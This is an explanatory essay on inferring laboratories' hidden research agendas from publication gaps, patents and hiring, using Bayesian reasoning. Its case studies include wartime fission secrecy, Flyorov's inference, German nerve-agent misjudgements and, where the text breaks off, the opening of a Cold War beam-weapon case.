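# Inferring a laboratory's hidden research agenda from its papers, patents and hiring

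## What can be inferred from public traces, and how to score an inference

Laboratories, companies and governments often pursue goals they have not announced. Intelligence services, rival firms and journalists try to infer those goals from public evidence, such as who publishes what, who applies for which patent, who is hiring, and who has stopped publishing. This is a branch of open-source intelligence, which draws on publicly available material, and it often uses bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, citations and co-authorship. In a famous success from 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb.

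A *hidden agenda* here means a capability goal that an organisation is working towards but has not announced. A *trace* is a public by-product of the research. The *ground truth* is what later became known about the project. A *false alarm* is inferring a project that did not exist or that had another purpose, and a *miss* is failing to infer a real one.

### Why secretive organisations leave traces

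A perfectly secretive laboratory would leave nothing to read. Few manage it, mostly because secrecy costs them something they want.

Papers are the clearest case. *Why do firms publish?* (Rotolo, Camerani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 studies of companies that publish research in journals when they could have kept it secret. Their motives include access to outside knowledge, reputation and patent strategy, but a secretive employer probably suffers most in recruitment. Scientists want credit, so firms that forbid publication probably have to pay them more. The premium is higher for people who trained at highly ranked institutions, who are presumably the people a secret project wants. Papers are late evidence, though. Even a preprint posted as soon as it is finished describes earlier work, and journal review adds months or years.

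Firms also sometimes publish to influence their competitors. A firm that is losing a patent race may publish so that the leader can no longer patent the next step, and a leader may publish to persuade the others to drop out. Rotolo and colleagues call this defensive publishing and note that it is the least tested of the motives for publishing, and that much of the literature consists of models. If it is common, a paper can be a poor guide to what its publisher is building.

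The law grants patent protection in exchange for disclosure, and an application usually becomes public about eighteen months after filing. Papers list co-authors and cite earlier work because authors owe credit to the people and work they rely on. These lists and citations are published with the paper and can reveal a collaboration or a borrowed method that the authors play down in the text. Later citations of the paper take years to accumulate.

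Hiring is usually the earliest trace, because a laboratory needs people before it has results, and it can't easily recruit strangers without telling them roughly what the job is. Advertisements disappear once someone fills the post, so their usefulness depends on somebody keeping copies. Epoch AI, the research group behind *Leading AI companies*, keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings. Staff moves become visible more slowly, when a researcher updates a profile or lists a new affiliation on a paper.

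A *silence signal* is the disappearance of papers or authors from a field where a reader would expect them. An organisation leaves this trace when it succeeds in hiding the others. The signal takes time to appear because journals keep publishing papers they already have after the laboratory stops submitting, and more months must then pass before the gap looks like more than chance.

A laboratory's silence on a topic is hard to interpret because most research goes unpublished anyway. Ronald Kostoff (2003), in *Science and Technology Text Mining*, written at the US Office of Naval Research, judged that only a very modest fraction of research is ever documented. People with a profitable breakthrough conceal it, people repairing a faulty product don't want to advertise the fault, and people rushing something to market regard writing it up as lost time. Classification also keeps work out of the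 open literature, but it is one cause among several.

Recent figures on AI companies are consistent with this. In a July 2026 preprint, described in a *Science* article by Celina Zhao that the blog Roughly Daily reproduces, the Stanford metascientist John Ioannidis and coauthors identified 317 AI "unicorns", private companies worth more than $1 billion. They looked for papers and preprints with a company researcher as first or last author. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI, with about 4,500 employees, had eight researchers with five or more. The count excludes blog posts and technical reports, where many AI companies now announce their work, so it understates how much they disclose. The silence signal is also unavailable for over half of this group, because a company that has never published cannot stop publishing.

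AI companies have been disclosing less. Stanford University (2025) reported that the average score in its transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The criteria changed between the two years, so the averages are hard to compare, but some companies' scores fell steeply. Meta's went from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. When much of an industry discloses less at the same time, the obvious explanation is commercial caution, so one company's silence is weak evidence of any particular secret.

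The AI cases use four technical terms. A *language model* is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions or write code. *Pretraining* is the first stage of training, in which the model learns to make these predictions. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. *Compute* is the computing capacity used to train, test or run AI models. It is an interesting trace because a company does not fully control it. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, frontier laboratories have stopped reporting how many parameters (adjustable numbers) their models contain, but outsiders can still estimate the compute used in training.

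### From a trace to a probability

How far should a trace move an analyst? Bayes' rule gives the answer. Write $H$ for the hypothesis that a laboratory has a secret project and $T$ for the trace:

$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{P(T \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(T \mid H)\,P(H) + P(T \mid \text{not } H)\,P(\text{not } H)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior probability. Before looking at any trace, a sensible analyst takes it from the *base rate*, which is how common such projects are among the organisations being watched.

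Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of laboratories in some field have a secret project. Of those with a project, 60% fall silent. Of the rest, 10% go through a lull anyway, because a grant ran out or the senior author left. A laboratory falls silent. Then

$$P(H \mid T) = \frac{0.60 \times 0.05}{0.60 \times 0.05 + 0.10 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.030}{0.125} = 24\%.$$

The silence makes the project nearly five times as likely, but the odds are still about three to one against it. The calculation is quicker in odds: the prior odds are 1 to 19, and silence is six times as common with a project as without one, so the new odds are 6 to 19. That factor of six is the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strong the trace is as evidence.

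The 10% figure, the share of ordinary laboratories that go quiet without a secret project, needs the most scrutiny. Analysts tend to think hard about whether a secret project would cause silence and much less about how often silence happens for other reasons. If 30% of ordinary laboratories go quiet, the probability that a silent laboratory is hiding a project drops below 10%. If half of them do, it is 6%, barely above the starting point. In a crowded field where everyone is racing to publish and only 2% of ordinary groups stop, it is 61%. With the original numbers, a laboratory that keeps publishing still has about a 2% chance of hiding a project.

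People often get this calculation wrong even when they have all the figures. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles written for CIA analysts, gives an example from the Vietnam War in the chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*. A fighter attacks an American reconnaissance flight at twilight, and the pilot identifies it as Cambodian. Tests show that the pilot makes such identifications correctly 80% of the time. Of the fighters in the area, 85% are Vietnamese and 15% are Cambodian. The probability that the plane was Cambodian is 41%, but most people say 80%. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones, so only 12 of the 29 planes reported as Cambodian would be Cambodian.

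Analysts can count fighter planes but have no count of secret research projects, so they have to judge the prior, and that judgement strongly affects the result. Given the same absence of papers, an analyst who starts with a 1% probability of a hidden project ends at 6%, and one who starts at 30% ends at 72%. Their disagreement comes from their priors, though they may think it is about what the missing papers mean.

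### Screening many laboratories at once

The base rate matters more when an analyst has no suspect in mind and screens a whole field. Suppose 2 of 200 laboratories have the project. Even a good screening method, one that flags 80% of real projects and only 5% of the other laboratories, will on average flag 1.6 of the 2 real projects and 9.9 of the other 198 laboratories. Only about 14% of those 11.5 flags will be correct.

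In document search, these two rates are called *precision*, the share of returned results that are relevant, and *recall*, the share of all relevant items that the search returns. *Scientific Literature*, a chapter for patent analysts from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, gives the example of a search that returns 30 pages, 20 of them relevant, and misses another 40 relevant ones. Its precision is two thirds and its recall is one third. The laboratory screen has high recall, 80%, but very low precision.

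An analyst can raise the share of correct flags by reducing false flags or by watching fewer laboratories. For even half the flags to be correct, the error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8%, which is hard to achieve with evidence as loose as a gap in a publication list. If the analyst has good reason to think that both projects are among 20 particular laboratories, applying the same method to only those 20 gives flags that are right 64% of the time, but it would miss any project elsewhere. Having only 14% of flags correct may be good enough if the next step is a closer look, but it would be a terrible basis for sanctions.

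### Several traces with one cause

An analyst with one weak trace naturally looks for more. Suppose a laboratory stops publishing papers, its researchers no longer appear as co-authors on other groups' papers, and its citations of a rival's work stop. If each of these traces had a likelihood ratio of six, and the analyst multiplied them, the 5% prior would rise to 92%.

That multiplication is wrong, because people who publish nothing have no co-authors and cite nobody. The correct calculation for a second trace asks how much it adds *once the analyst knows the first*:

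$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(T_1 \mid H)}{P(T_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(T_2 \mid T_1, H)}{P(T_2 \mid T_1, \text{not } H)}$$

If the papers have stopped, the co-authorships will have stopped too, whether the reason is a secret project or a new legal department. The last fraction is therefore close to one, and the probability stays at 24%.

A job advertisement for an unusual kind of specialist can be a trace with a separate origin. If 30% of laboratories with the project would place one and 10% of the others would, whether or not they have gone quiet, the ratio is only three. That is weaker than any of the traces above, but seeing the advertisement raises the probability from 24% to 49%. The two traces may still share a cause, because a company that turns from research to products will publish less and hire more.

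### Five scores

Once the ground truth is out, "was the analyst right?" is usually too blunt a question. Somebody can be right that a laboratory is hiding something and wrong about nearly everything else. So an inference gets five scores:

- **Field:** the area of research, such as nuclear physics or language models.
- **Method:** the technical route the project took.
- **Purpose:** what the result was for.
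- **Scale:** how large the effort was, in people, money or compute.
- **Timing:** when the project began, or when it would deliver.

Papers mostly provide evidence of a laboratory's field and methods. Its purpose is harder to infer, especially in *dual-use research*, which can serve both a civilian and a harmful or military purpose, because the same experiment can yield the same paper whichever purpose the laboratory has.

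The more claims an analyst makes, the more likely it is that at least one is wrong. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* points out that a scenario of three events, each 70% likely, has a probability of 34%, and that adding a fourth lowers it to 24%. If the five scores are independent and each has a 70% chance of being right, all five will be right only 17% of the time. People tend to average such probabilities when they should multiply them, which is why a detailed story about a secret programme feels more convincing than a simple one.

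Nobody can mark a vague inference wrong. The same chapter describes an analyst who wrote that a cease-fire "could be broken within a week" and meant about a 30% chance. A colleague who had helped with the article thought the chance was about 80%, and both had believed that they agreed. Dates matter as much as percentages. An event with a 5% chance of happening in any one month has a 46% chance of happening within a year, so "they will probably announce it at some point" is hardly a prediction without a date.

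In national security, inferences precise enough to score are scarce. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, gives three reasons: the important events are rare, practitioners seldom state explicit probabilities, and the judgements that matter most are often classified. Scorers should also keep in mind Friedman's point that a wrong judgement was not necessarily unreasonable. With the numbers above, an analyst who puts the chance of a secret project at 24% has calculated correctly, even though the project will exist in about one case in four.

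### Remembered successes and clear signals

Past cases are a biased sample. People judge how common something is by how easily they can recall examples (the availability heuristic), and a physicist who deduces the atomic bomb from a library shelf is easy to recall. Histories leave out false alarms, such as the ten or so laboratories that the screen above wrongly flagged. Some misses are never discovered because the hidden project never comes to light. Famous cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often such inferences succeed, though they can still show how the inferences work and where they fail.

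Hindsight also does damage, by changing how the evidence looks. Roberta Wohlstetter, the historian of Pearl Harbor, wrote, "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Heuer's book, published by the CIA (1999), describes experiments in which people read a 150-word account of an obscure conflict and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. When the account was of the war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, those who did not know how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those who had been told that the British won gave it 57%, although they were supposed to judge from the account alone. Across six such experiments with 547 people, learning an outcome roughly doubled its apparent probability. Most importantly for reading traces, it also changed which facts in the account people thought relevant.

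The subjects were students, but Heuer thought the results would also apply to professionals. His informal trial with CIA analysts supported this, though not very clearly. Warning people about the bias did not eliminate it. In the CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen*, Jack Davis adds that critics of past analysis exaggerate how well they would have done themselves.

Memory is also unreliable. In another experiment, 119 people estimated the probabilities of various outcomes of President Nixon's 1972 trips to Peking and Moscow. When asked three to six months later what they had predicted, 84% remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. So a memoir in which an analyst recalls having known all along is poor evidence, and a letter or memo dated before the truth came out is much better.

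Heuer suggests only one remedy, which is to ask whether the opposite outcome would also have looked predictable from the same information. If a laboratory stopped publishing and turned out to be building a weapon, the question is whether the same gap in its papers would now look like an obvious sign of lost funding if that had been the cause.

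## When physics papers disappeared: fission and nerve agents, 1939–1945

Other physicists created the gap in the journals that Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942, after arguing for more than a year about whether to do so. They were studying nuclear fission, the splitting of a heavy atom's nucleus, which became public knowledge at the start of 1939. If each split released enough neutrons (uncharged particles from the nucleus) to split further nuclei, it could start a chain reaction, which might provide a new source of power or a bomb. Newspapers soon discussed both. In *Nuclear Fission*, a study of how people reacted in 1939, Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986) found that the possibility of a bomb was common knowledge, though nuclear physicists tended to think that the next generation would build it.

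### Szilard's campaign for secrecy

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933, before anyone knew of a nucleus that could sustain one. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should show dangerous results only to each other. The historian Spencer Weart reconstructed these events from private papers and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). He writes that British physicists were unenthusiastic about the proposal. They thought, correctly, that the chain reactions Szilard then had in mind were unworkable, and they suspected him of wanting to make money from the patent.

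By January 1939 Szilard was unemployed in New York. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep fission work secret, and Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, but Szilard thought it more cautious to assume that it would work.

Szilard himself then inferred secret research from a telegram. He recalled many years later that a secretary at Columbia had opened it by mistake, and that he had learned it read "JOLIOT'S EXPERIMENTS SECRET." Frédéric Joliot led a nuclear physics group in Paris, and Szilard had little doubt that the experiments were on fission. He was right that Joliot's group was working on fission. But Joliot began those experiments only in late January, after the colleague to whom the telegram was addressed had left Paris. It isn't clear what the telegram was about, and it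 may have had nothing to do with fission.

On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Joliot that a bomb might be possible, that physicists might have to stop publishing, and that he would send a cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, as he supposed every nuclear laboratory was, but he did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by mid-March, when the French group published its discovery that fission releases neutrons.

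The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and another Hungarian refugee, Edward Teller, talked Fermi into asking the journal to hold the papers. Fermi disliked the idea but said he would go along with the majority. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no longer a secret to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial number. He argued that if the Americans held out, Joliot would have to join them, because they would see his results without showing him theirs.

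Victor Weisskopf, a physicist who was friendly with one of Joliot's colleagues, cabled the full plan to Paris on 31 March. Physicists would keep submitting papers to journals to establish who had discovered what and when, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Physicists could then keep their results secret with much less harm to their careers, and support came quickly. Two leading British physicists, Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft, backed the plan. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was likely or that anyone could keep the secret, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The plan's organizers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, whose office handled nearly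 every important American physics paper.

The remaining group, the French, cabled around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had reported the Washington group's work in February. Szilard replied that the Washington work concerned a different and harmless effect. Joliot's final answer was "MY OPINION IS TO PUBLISH NOW".

Joliot's group had several reasons for continuing to publish. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues could hardly believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact. As far as they knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia physics were promoting it. If others published first, the French would lose the credit and perhaps the money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They also doubted that manuscripts circulating in four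 countries would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union.

On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of the number of neutrons released per fission. In Britain the physicist George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, scientists wrote independently to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

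### How American physicists censored themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain withheld papers on fission and on anything else of even remote military interest. Scientists in the neutral United States went on publishing much as before. Szilard had helped bring about a government uranium committee and hoped it would do something about secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral observing one of its rare meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

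Szilard had already begun holding back papers. He had asked the *Physical Review* to delay his own paper on reactors, and he persuaded a graduate student to withhold a thesis that was already in proof. He also tried to stop Fermi from publishing a measurement showing that a common material would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist responsible for the Columbia group, asked him to keep it secret. German physicists later got the same measurement wrong and gave up on the material. Weart thinks Fermi's figure could have changed the direction of their work. In late May Szilard persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper that described the easiest route to a bomb, though Turner did not realise it did.

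Then the 15 June issue of the *Physical Review* carried a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of the process in Turner's paper without seeing its connection with fission. Protests from as far away as Britain helped a plan that Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had just begun to promote. Breit had become chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee and was writing to journal editors on his own initiative. Under his plan, editors sent him fission papers before publication, and his committee circulated them by post, released the harmless ones and held the rest. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. Within a few weeks the censorship covered all American fission research.

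The physicists stopped publishing because they feared a German bomb. They did so without government help, before the United States had a serious bomb project. An outsider who noticed the missing papers in the autumn of 1940 could easily have concluded, wrongly, that America was building a weapon. By 1942, the same gap would have supported that conclusion correctly.

### What Flyorov noticed

Flyorov had a personal reason to look for American papers on fission. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei sometimes split with nothing striking them. No American responded to this important discovery. Igor Golovin, an associate of Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who later led the Soviet bomb project, said the lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb. His remark comes third-hand, from the bookseller J. F.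 Ptak, who quotes it from a book by the American weapons physicist Herbert York. The dates are consistent with it, however. The report appeared in July 1940, just as Breit's plan was taking hold, so any American reply would have needed approval from Breit's committee.

This was an early version of the silence signal, and it was more specific than a general fall in the number of papers. An author knows roughly who should be interested in a result, and can ask why those people have neither confirmed nor disputed it.

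By 1942 Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army. According to a short biography, Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he came across some recent foreign journals and found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. In fuller versions of the story, the physicists who used to write those articles had stopped publishing altogether. This matters because physicists who had merely lost interest in fission would have published about something else. Flyorov concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons and that all their work was secret. In April he wrote to Stalin, recommending that Soviet nuclear research resume and that the country start building a bomb.

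Flyorov's letter is very good evidence that somebody made this inference, because he wrote it three years before Hiroshima, without the benefit of hindsight.

Fourteen months earlier, a Soviet scientist, Maslov (1941), had already argued in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR* that a chain reaction was feasible and that the state should organise work on its military use. He based his case on a large number of recent research papers, most of them foreign. Soviet scientists had learned from such papers that a bomb might be possible, and when the papers stopped appearing, Flyorov suspected that somebody was trying to make one.

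### What Soviet spies had already reported

Soviet intelligence had reached the same conclusion months before Flyorov did. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that reports of massive British and American efforts to build an atomic bomb arrived shortly after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. Until then, the prevailing assumption was that nobody could develop one in the foreseeable future. They credit the reports with making the Kremlin take an interest in its own nuclear scientists.

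A document from inside the security service partly supports them. In *Letter from Boris Merkulov to Lavrenty Beria* (1944), the head of state security told Beria, his superior, that agents abroad had supplied important data in 1942 and 1943 on the start of the American work. Merkulov had an obvious interest in claiming credit, and historians dispute what he wrote about the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. But the letter was secret, and Beria was in a position to know whether the agents had delivered anything.

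The events after Flyorov's letter do not show that it had much effect. The State Defence Committee, the Soviet war cabinet, issued its order on uranium work on 28 September 1942, according to a history of the project by the Russian weapons institute VNIITF. That was about five months after the letter and more than a year after the first intelligence reports. Flyorov came back from the front in 1943, and even the admiring sketch in Scientific Russia attributes his return to intelligence that had confirmed the Western work.

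Spies could also learn things that no journal published. *Soviet nuclear espionage in the USA during World War II* argues that spies obtained essential details of American methods and that Kurchatov's group of physicists evaluated what they sent. A gap in the *Physical Review* could not have helped Kurchatov choose between methods.

So the letter probably mattered little to the decision to build a Soviet bomb, but it may have been useful as a check on the reports from Soviet agents. Soviet officials had reason to wonder whether the British and Americans were feeding those agents false stories, and Flyorov had reached his conclusion without seeing any of the reports. The British and Americans could have withheld papers from the journals as part of an elaborate deception, but they would have had to start in 1940.

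### What Peierls and Fuchs read in German lecture lists

British scientists faced the same question about Germany, and two of them tried to answer it from print. Rudolf Peierls was a Berlin-born physicist at Birmingham who in March 1940 had written, with Otto Frisch, the memorandum that convinced British officials a bomb was feasible. He had studied with Arnold Sommerfeld in Munich and worked with Werner Heisenberg in Leipzig, as Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* (2025) recounts, so he knew who mattered in German physics and what they normally did. Klaus Fuchs, another refugee from Germany, worked with him. (Fuchs was also passing British atomic secrets to Moscow, which is one more reason why Stalin's officials did not depend on the journals.)

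German periodicals still reached Britain, and one regularly listed the physics lectures at German universities. Peierls reasoned that a crash programme to build a bomb would need a large share of the country's good physicists, whose names would then disappear from the lists. He recalled that most of them were still in their usual places, teaching their usual subjects, and he took this to mean that Germany had no large bomb project. The best-known account of this work is his own, published decades later, so it calls for the same caution as any memoir.

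University course lists were useful for judging the scale of a secret programme, but they were a poor way to find a small one. A programme the size of the American one would have emptied physics departments, and no ministry could easily have faked the lectures, because students had to attend them. German Army Ordnance had taken over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin at the start of the war to pursue fission, but course lists would have revealed little about it because it was a research institute. A physicist could also advise a secret project on some days of the week and lecture on the others.

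Alsos, an American intelligence mission that followed the Allied armies into Europe, established how far German nuclear research had progressed. Papers that its scientists seized in Strasbourg in November 1944 indicated that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. In April 1945 the mission reached Haigerloch in southern Germany and found a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction. *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995) describes the German team working day and night in the last weeks of the war for something they did not know the Allies had already achieved.

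So Germany did have a project, and its leaders knew it could lead to a bomb. The same article includes a talk from February 1942 in which Heisenberg explained to senior officials how to obtain the material for one. But the work was spread over nine institutes whose directors set their own objectives, and the number of scientists on it fell as many turned to more urgent war research. After the war the Allies secretly recorded ten captured German scientists at Farm Hall, an English country house. The transcripts are incomplete and survive mostly in translation. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, historians have generally taken them to confirm Mark Walker's 1989 history, in which the German project never grew beyond laboratory scale.

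Peierls was right about the scale, but the Allies did not fully trust his lecture lists. In 1944 American intelligence still sent an agent, the former baseball catcher Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zürich. According to the course notes *From the Discovery of Nuclear Fission to the Atomic Bomb*, Berg had orders to kill Heisenberg if it turned out that the Germans were succeeding.

### The silence that the Germans misread

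In December 1936, a chemist looking for pesticides at the German company I.G. Farben accidentally discovered the first German nerve agent, a poison that attacks the nervous system. A 1935 ordinance required the firm to report such discoveries to the War Office, according to the historical section of *Organophosphate Chemical Nerve Agents, Oxidative Stress, and NADPH Oxidase Inhibitors*. The military then developed the agent in secret. The Germans wrongly believed that the Allies had something comparable.

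*The Rise of CB Weapons* (1971), a history of chemical and biological warfare from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), offers a partial explanation. American publications stopped mentioning insecticide research. The Germans had discovered their own nerve agents through such research, so they took the silence to mean that the Americans had discovered them too. The Americans were actually hiding the development of DDT, an insecticide that protects soldiers by killing the lice that carry typhus and the mosquitoes that carry malaria.

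The evidence for this is weak. SIPRI introduces it as a story that "has often been quoted" and takes it from Frederic Brown's study of American chemical warfare policy. It does not name the analyst who drew the inference, give a date or cite a German document. Flyorov's letter is much better evidence.

Retellings have also changed the story. AirVectors' *A History Of Chemical Warfare*, a popular account, describes the missing papers as covering the whole chemical family that includes nerve agents, and wrongly places DDT in that family. A censor who wanted only to hide DDT would have had no reason to remove those papers. The historian Jonathan Tucker, whose *War of Nerves* is a standard account of these weapons, supports the broader claim that German intelligence believed both the United States and the Soviet Union had developed similar agents, according to a summary in *World War II air campaign*.

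The dates are a bigger problem for the idea that missing papers led Germany to believe its enemies had nerve agents. The Swiss company Geigy, which made DDT, told the American military attaché in Berne how well it worked against lice in August 1942, according to *Now It Can Be Told*, an account of DDT's development. American secrecy about DDT is unlikely to have begun much earlier. But SIPRI describes Germany as already believing in 1940 that its enemies had nerve agents, while it was struggling to build factories for its own. If both dates are right, the missing papers can at most have strengthened a belief that Germany already held.

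The Germans also misread other evidence. Chemists in the Russian city of Kazan had long specialised in the relevant family of compounds, so the Germans felt that the Soviet Union must have nerve agents. They inferred this from published papers, mistaking the ability to make nerve agents for having made them. Captured Allied gas masks contained a new filter material, which the Germans took as a sign of some unknown class of weapon, but the Allies were preoccupied with a poison long known to chemists. According to SIPRI, the Germans could not believe that the Allies had failed to find what German chemists had found.

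The Germans were partly right about the field. By 1941 the British chemist Bernard Saunders had made a related, much less deadly compound, but the Allies had none of the nerve agents that the Germans feared.

This mistake may have stopped Hitler from using gas, but Germany had good reasons for restraint even without Allied nerve agents. History News Network's *Did Nazi scientist save Britain from Hitler's deadly gas* reports a claim by the chemist Frank Dinan that Otto Ambros, an I.G. Farben board member, made Hitler reconsider by exaggerating the Allies' ability to retaliate with chemical weapons. By 1944 the Allies also commanded the air, German civilians had poor protection against gas of any kind, and Allied planners were ready to answer a gas attack on the Normandy beaches with massive gas raids on German cities. SIPRI concludes that Germany held back mainly because it feared such raids.

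### What the Allies missed

The Allies made the opposite mistake, which is better documented. In June 1942, *Nerve Gas*, an item in a U.S. War Department intelligence bulletin, passed on unconfirmed reports that the Germans had used a "nerve gas" in Russia. The army's chemical warfare service commented that American chemists knew of no practicable agent with the properties described, but promised to keep investigating because the rumours were so persistent.

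The rumours were right that the weapons existed but probably wrong about Russia, since historians have found no sign that Germany used them in battle. *Overall View of Chemical and Biochemical Weapons* reports that Germany went on to produce more than 12,000 tons of one nerve agent. According to SIPRI, Allied intelligence kept receiving stories about new German agents with astounding properties and rating the stories as unreliable. The Allies confirmed that the weapons existed only in April 1945, when their troops captured the first stocks. Even then, many Allied experts thought little of the agent until they learned of the work on a second one.

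German journals would have given a reader very little evidence that nerve agents had been discovered. The 1935 ordinance sent the discovery to the War Office before scientists could debate it openly, so there was no run of papers to stop. But laboratories in several countries had competed to publish on fission in 1939, so the gap was conspicuous when the Americans stopped publishing.

The American chemists and the German officials both made the mistake of judging what the other side's laboratories could do by their own. The Germans had nerve agents and assumed that any competent enemy would have them too, while the Americans, who had none, doubted that anyone could make them.

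### Why one silence was a good sign of a weapon and the other was not

The table gives the five scores for each inference. "No claim" means the inference, as recorded in surviving sources, did not cover the point.

| Inference | Field | Method | Purpose | Scale | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flyorov, 1942: Western scientists are working on a bomb | Right | No claim | Right | No claim | Right |
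| Peierls and Fuchs: Germany has no large bomb project | Right | No claim | No claim | Right | Right |
| German officials: silence about insecticides means that the Americans have nerve agents | Partly right | Wrong | Wrong | No claim | Wrong |
| American chemists, 1942: nobody can make a practicable nerve agent | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

Flyorov scores well in the table partly because he claimed so little and partly because his timing was lucky. The gap in publications was almost two years old when he wrote, and for much of that time it had been a false alarm. If the story is true, the German officials get partial credit for identifying the field, because the Americans really were hiding insecticide research.

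In both cases the reader correctly inferred from the missing papers that somebody was keeping a secret of military value. Inferring a weapon also required ruling out other reasons for secrecy, and these were very different in the two fields. A physicist in 1942 could think of few other reasons why the Americans would suddenly stop publishing on fission. The subject was new, careers depended on publishing first, and physicists had heard that it might lead to a bomb. The main alternative was secret work on reactors, which would also have been worrying. The end of public references to insecticides was much weaker evidence of a weapon, with a likelihood ratio not far above one. Any army about to fight in malarial country would want to keep a very good insecticide to itself, whether or not its chemists had thought of nerve agents.

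Prior beliefs made the difference larger. Flyorov's came from published physics that anyone could check, while the Germans' came from their own secret discovery of nerve agents. When an insecticide paper went missing, they thought first of a nerve agent.

A more careful German analyst could have checked which scientists had stopped publishing. If the Americans had been working on nerve agents, the chemists and pharmacologists who studied that family of poisons should have stopped. If they were hiding an insecticide, the missing authors should have included entomologists and specialists in typhus and malaria. Flyorov could have similarly checked whether the *Physical Review* was also publishing fewer papers on other branches of physics. A wider decline would have suggested a general wartime shortage of time and staff.

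## Soviet beam weapons and biological weapons: a false alarm and a dismissed warning

Soviet physicists and biologists kept publishing during the Cold War in fields with obvious military uses, so their American readers had no halt in publication to interpret, like the one Flyorov noticed in 1942. They argued instead about what the published work was for, and in two of these arguments good evidence eventually showed who was right. In the 1970s the head of US Air Force intelligence wrongly warned that the Soviet Union was close to having a beam weapon that could destroy nuclear missiles in flight. In 1984 *The Wall Street Journal* warned that Soviet biologists were using genetic engineering to make weapons banned by treaty. Prominent scientists dismissed the articles, mostly for good reasons, but the weapons programme existed.

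### Keegan's evidence for a beam weapon

A charged-particle beam weapon would accelerate atomic particles to nearly the speed of light and fire them at incoming warheads. The United States had tried to develop one under the code name Seesaw but gave up after several years. Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, came to believe that the Soviets were succeeding. Pike (1992) recounts in *The Death-Beam Gap* that Keegan began following the Soviet work in 1973, spent two years from 1975 trying to persuade the rest of the government, and went public after retiring in January 1977.

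Most of what the public learned came from *Article on Soviet Beam Weapons* (Robinson, 1977), a long story in the trade journal *Aviation Week & Space Technology*. Its sources were mainly unnamed officials and physicists, many of whom clearly sympathised with Keegan.

Keegan's case centred on a site about 35 miles south of Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The Air Force called it PNUT, for "possible nuclear underground test". The CIA preferred a more neutral name, URDF-3, for "unidentified research and development facility three". The main building was 700 feet long, with concrete walls ten feet thick. American satellites photographed workers digging four holes through solid granite and hollowing out a chamber below. In another building, workers made curved steel segments, enough for two spheres about 18 metres across. Some officials thought the spheres would capture the energy of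 nuclear explosions to power the beam.

Tank cars near the site carried liquid hydrogen, which Keegan's staff thought the Soviets needed to keep a vacuum in the long tubes the beam would travel through. Five rings of sensors surrounded the main building. The first analysts to see the sensors thought they monitored clouds of hydrogen gas, but the spacing was so precise that others decided the sensors must be tracking the beam.

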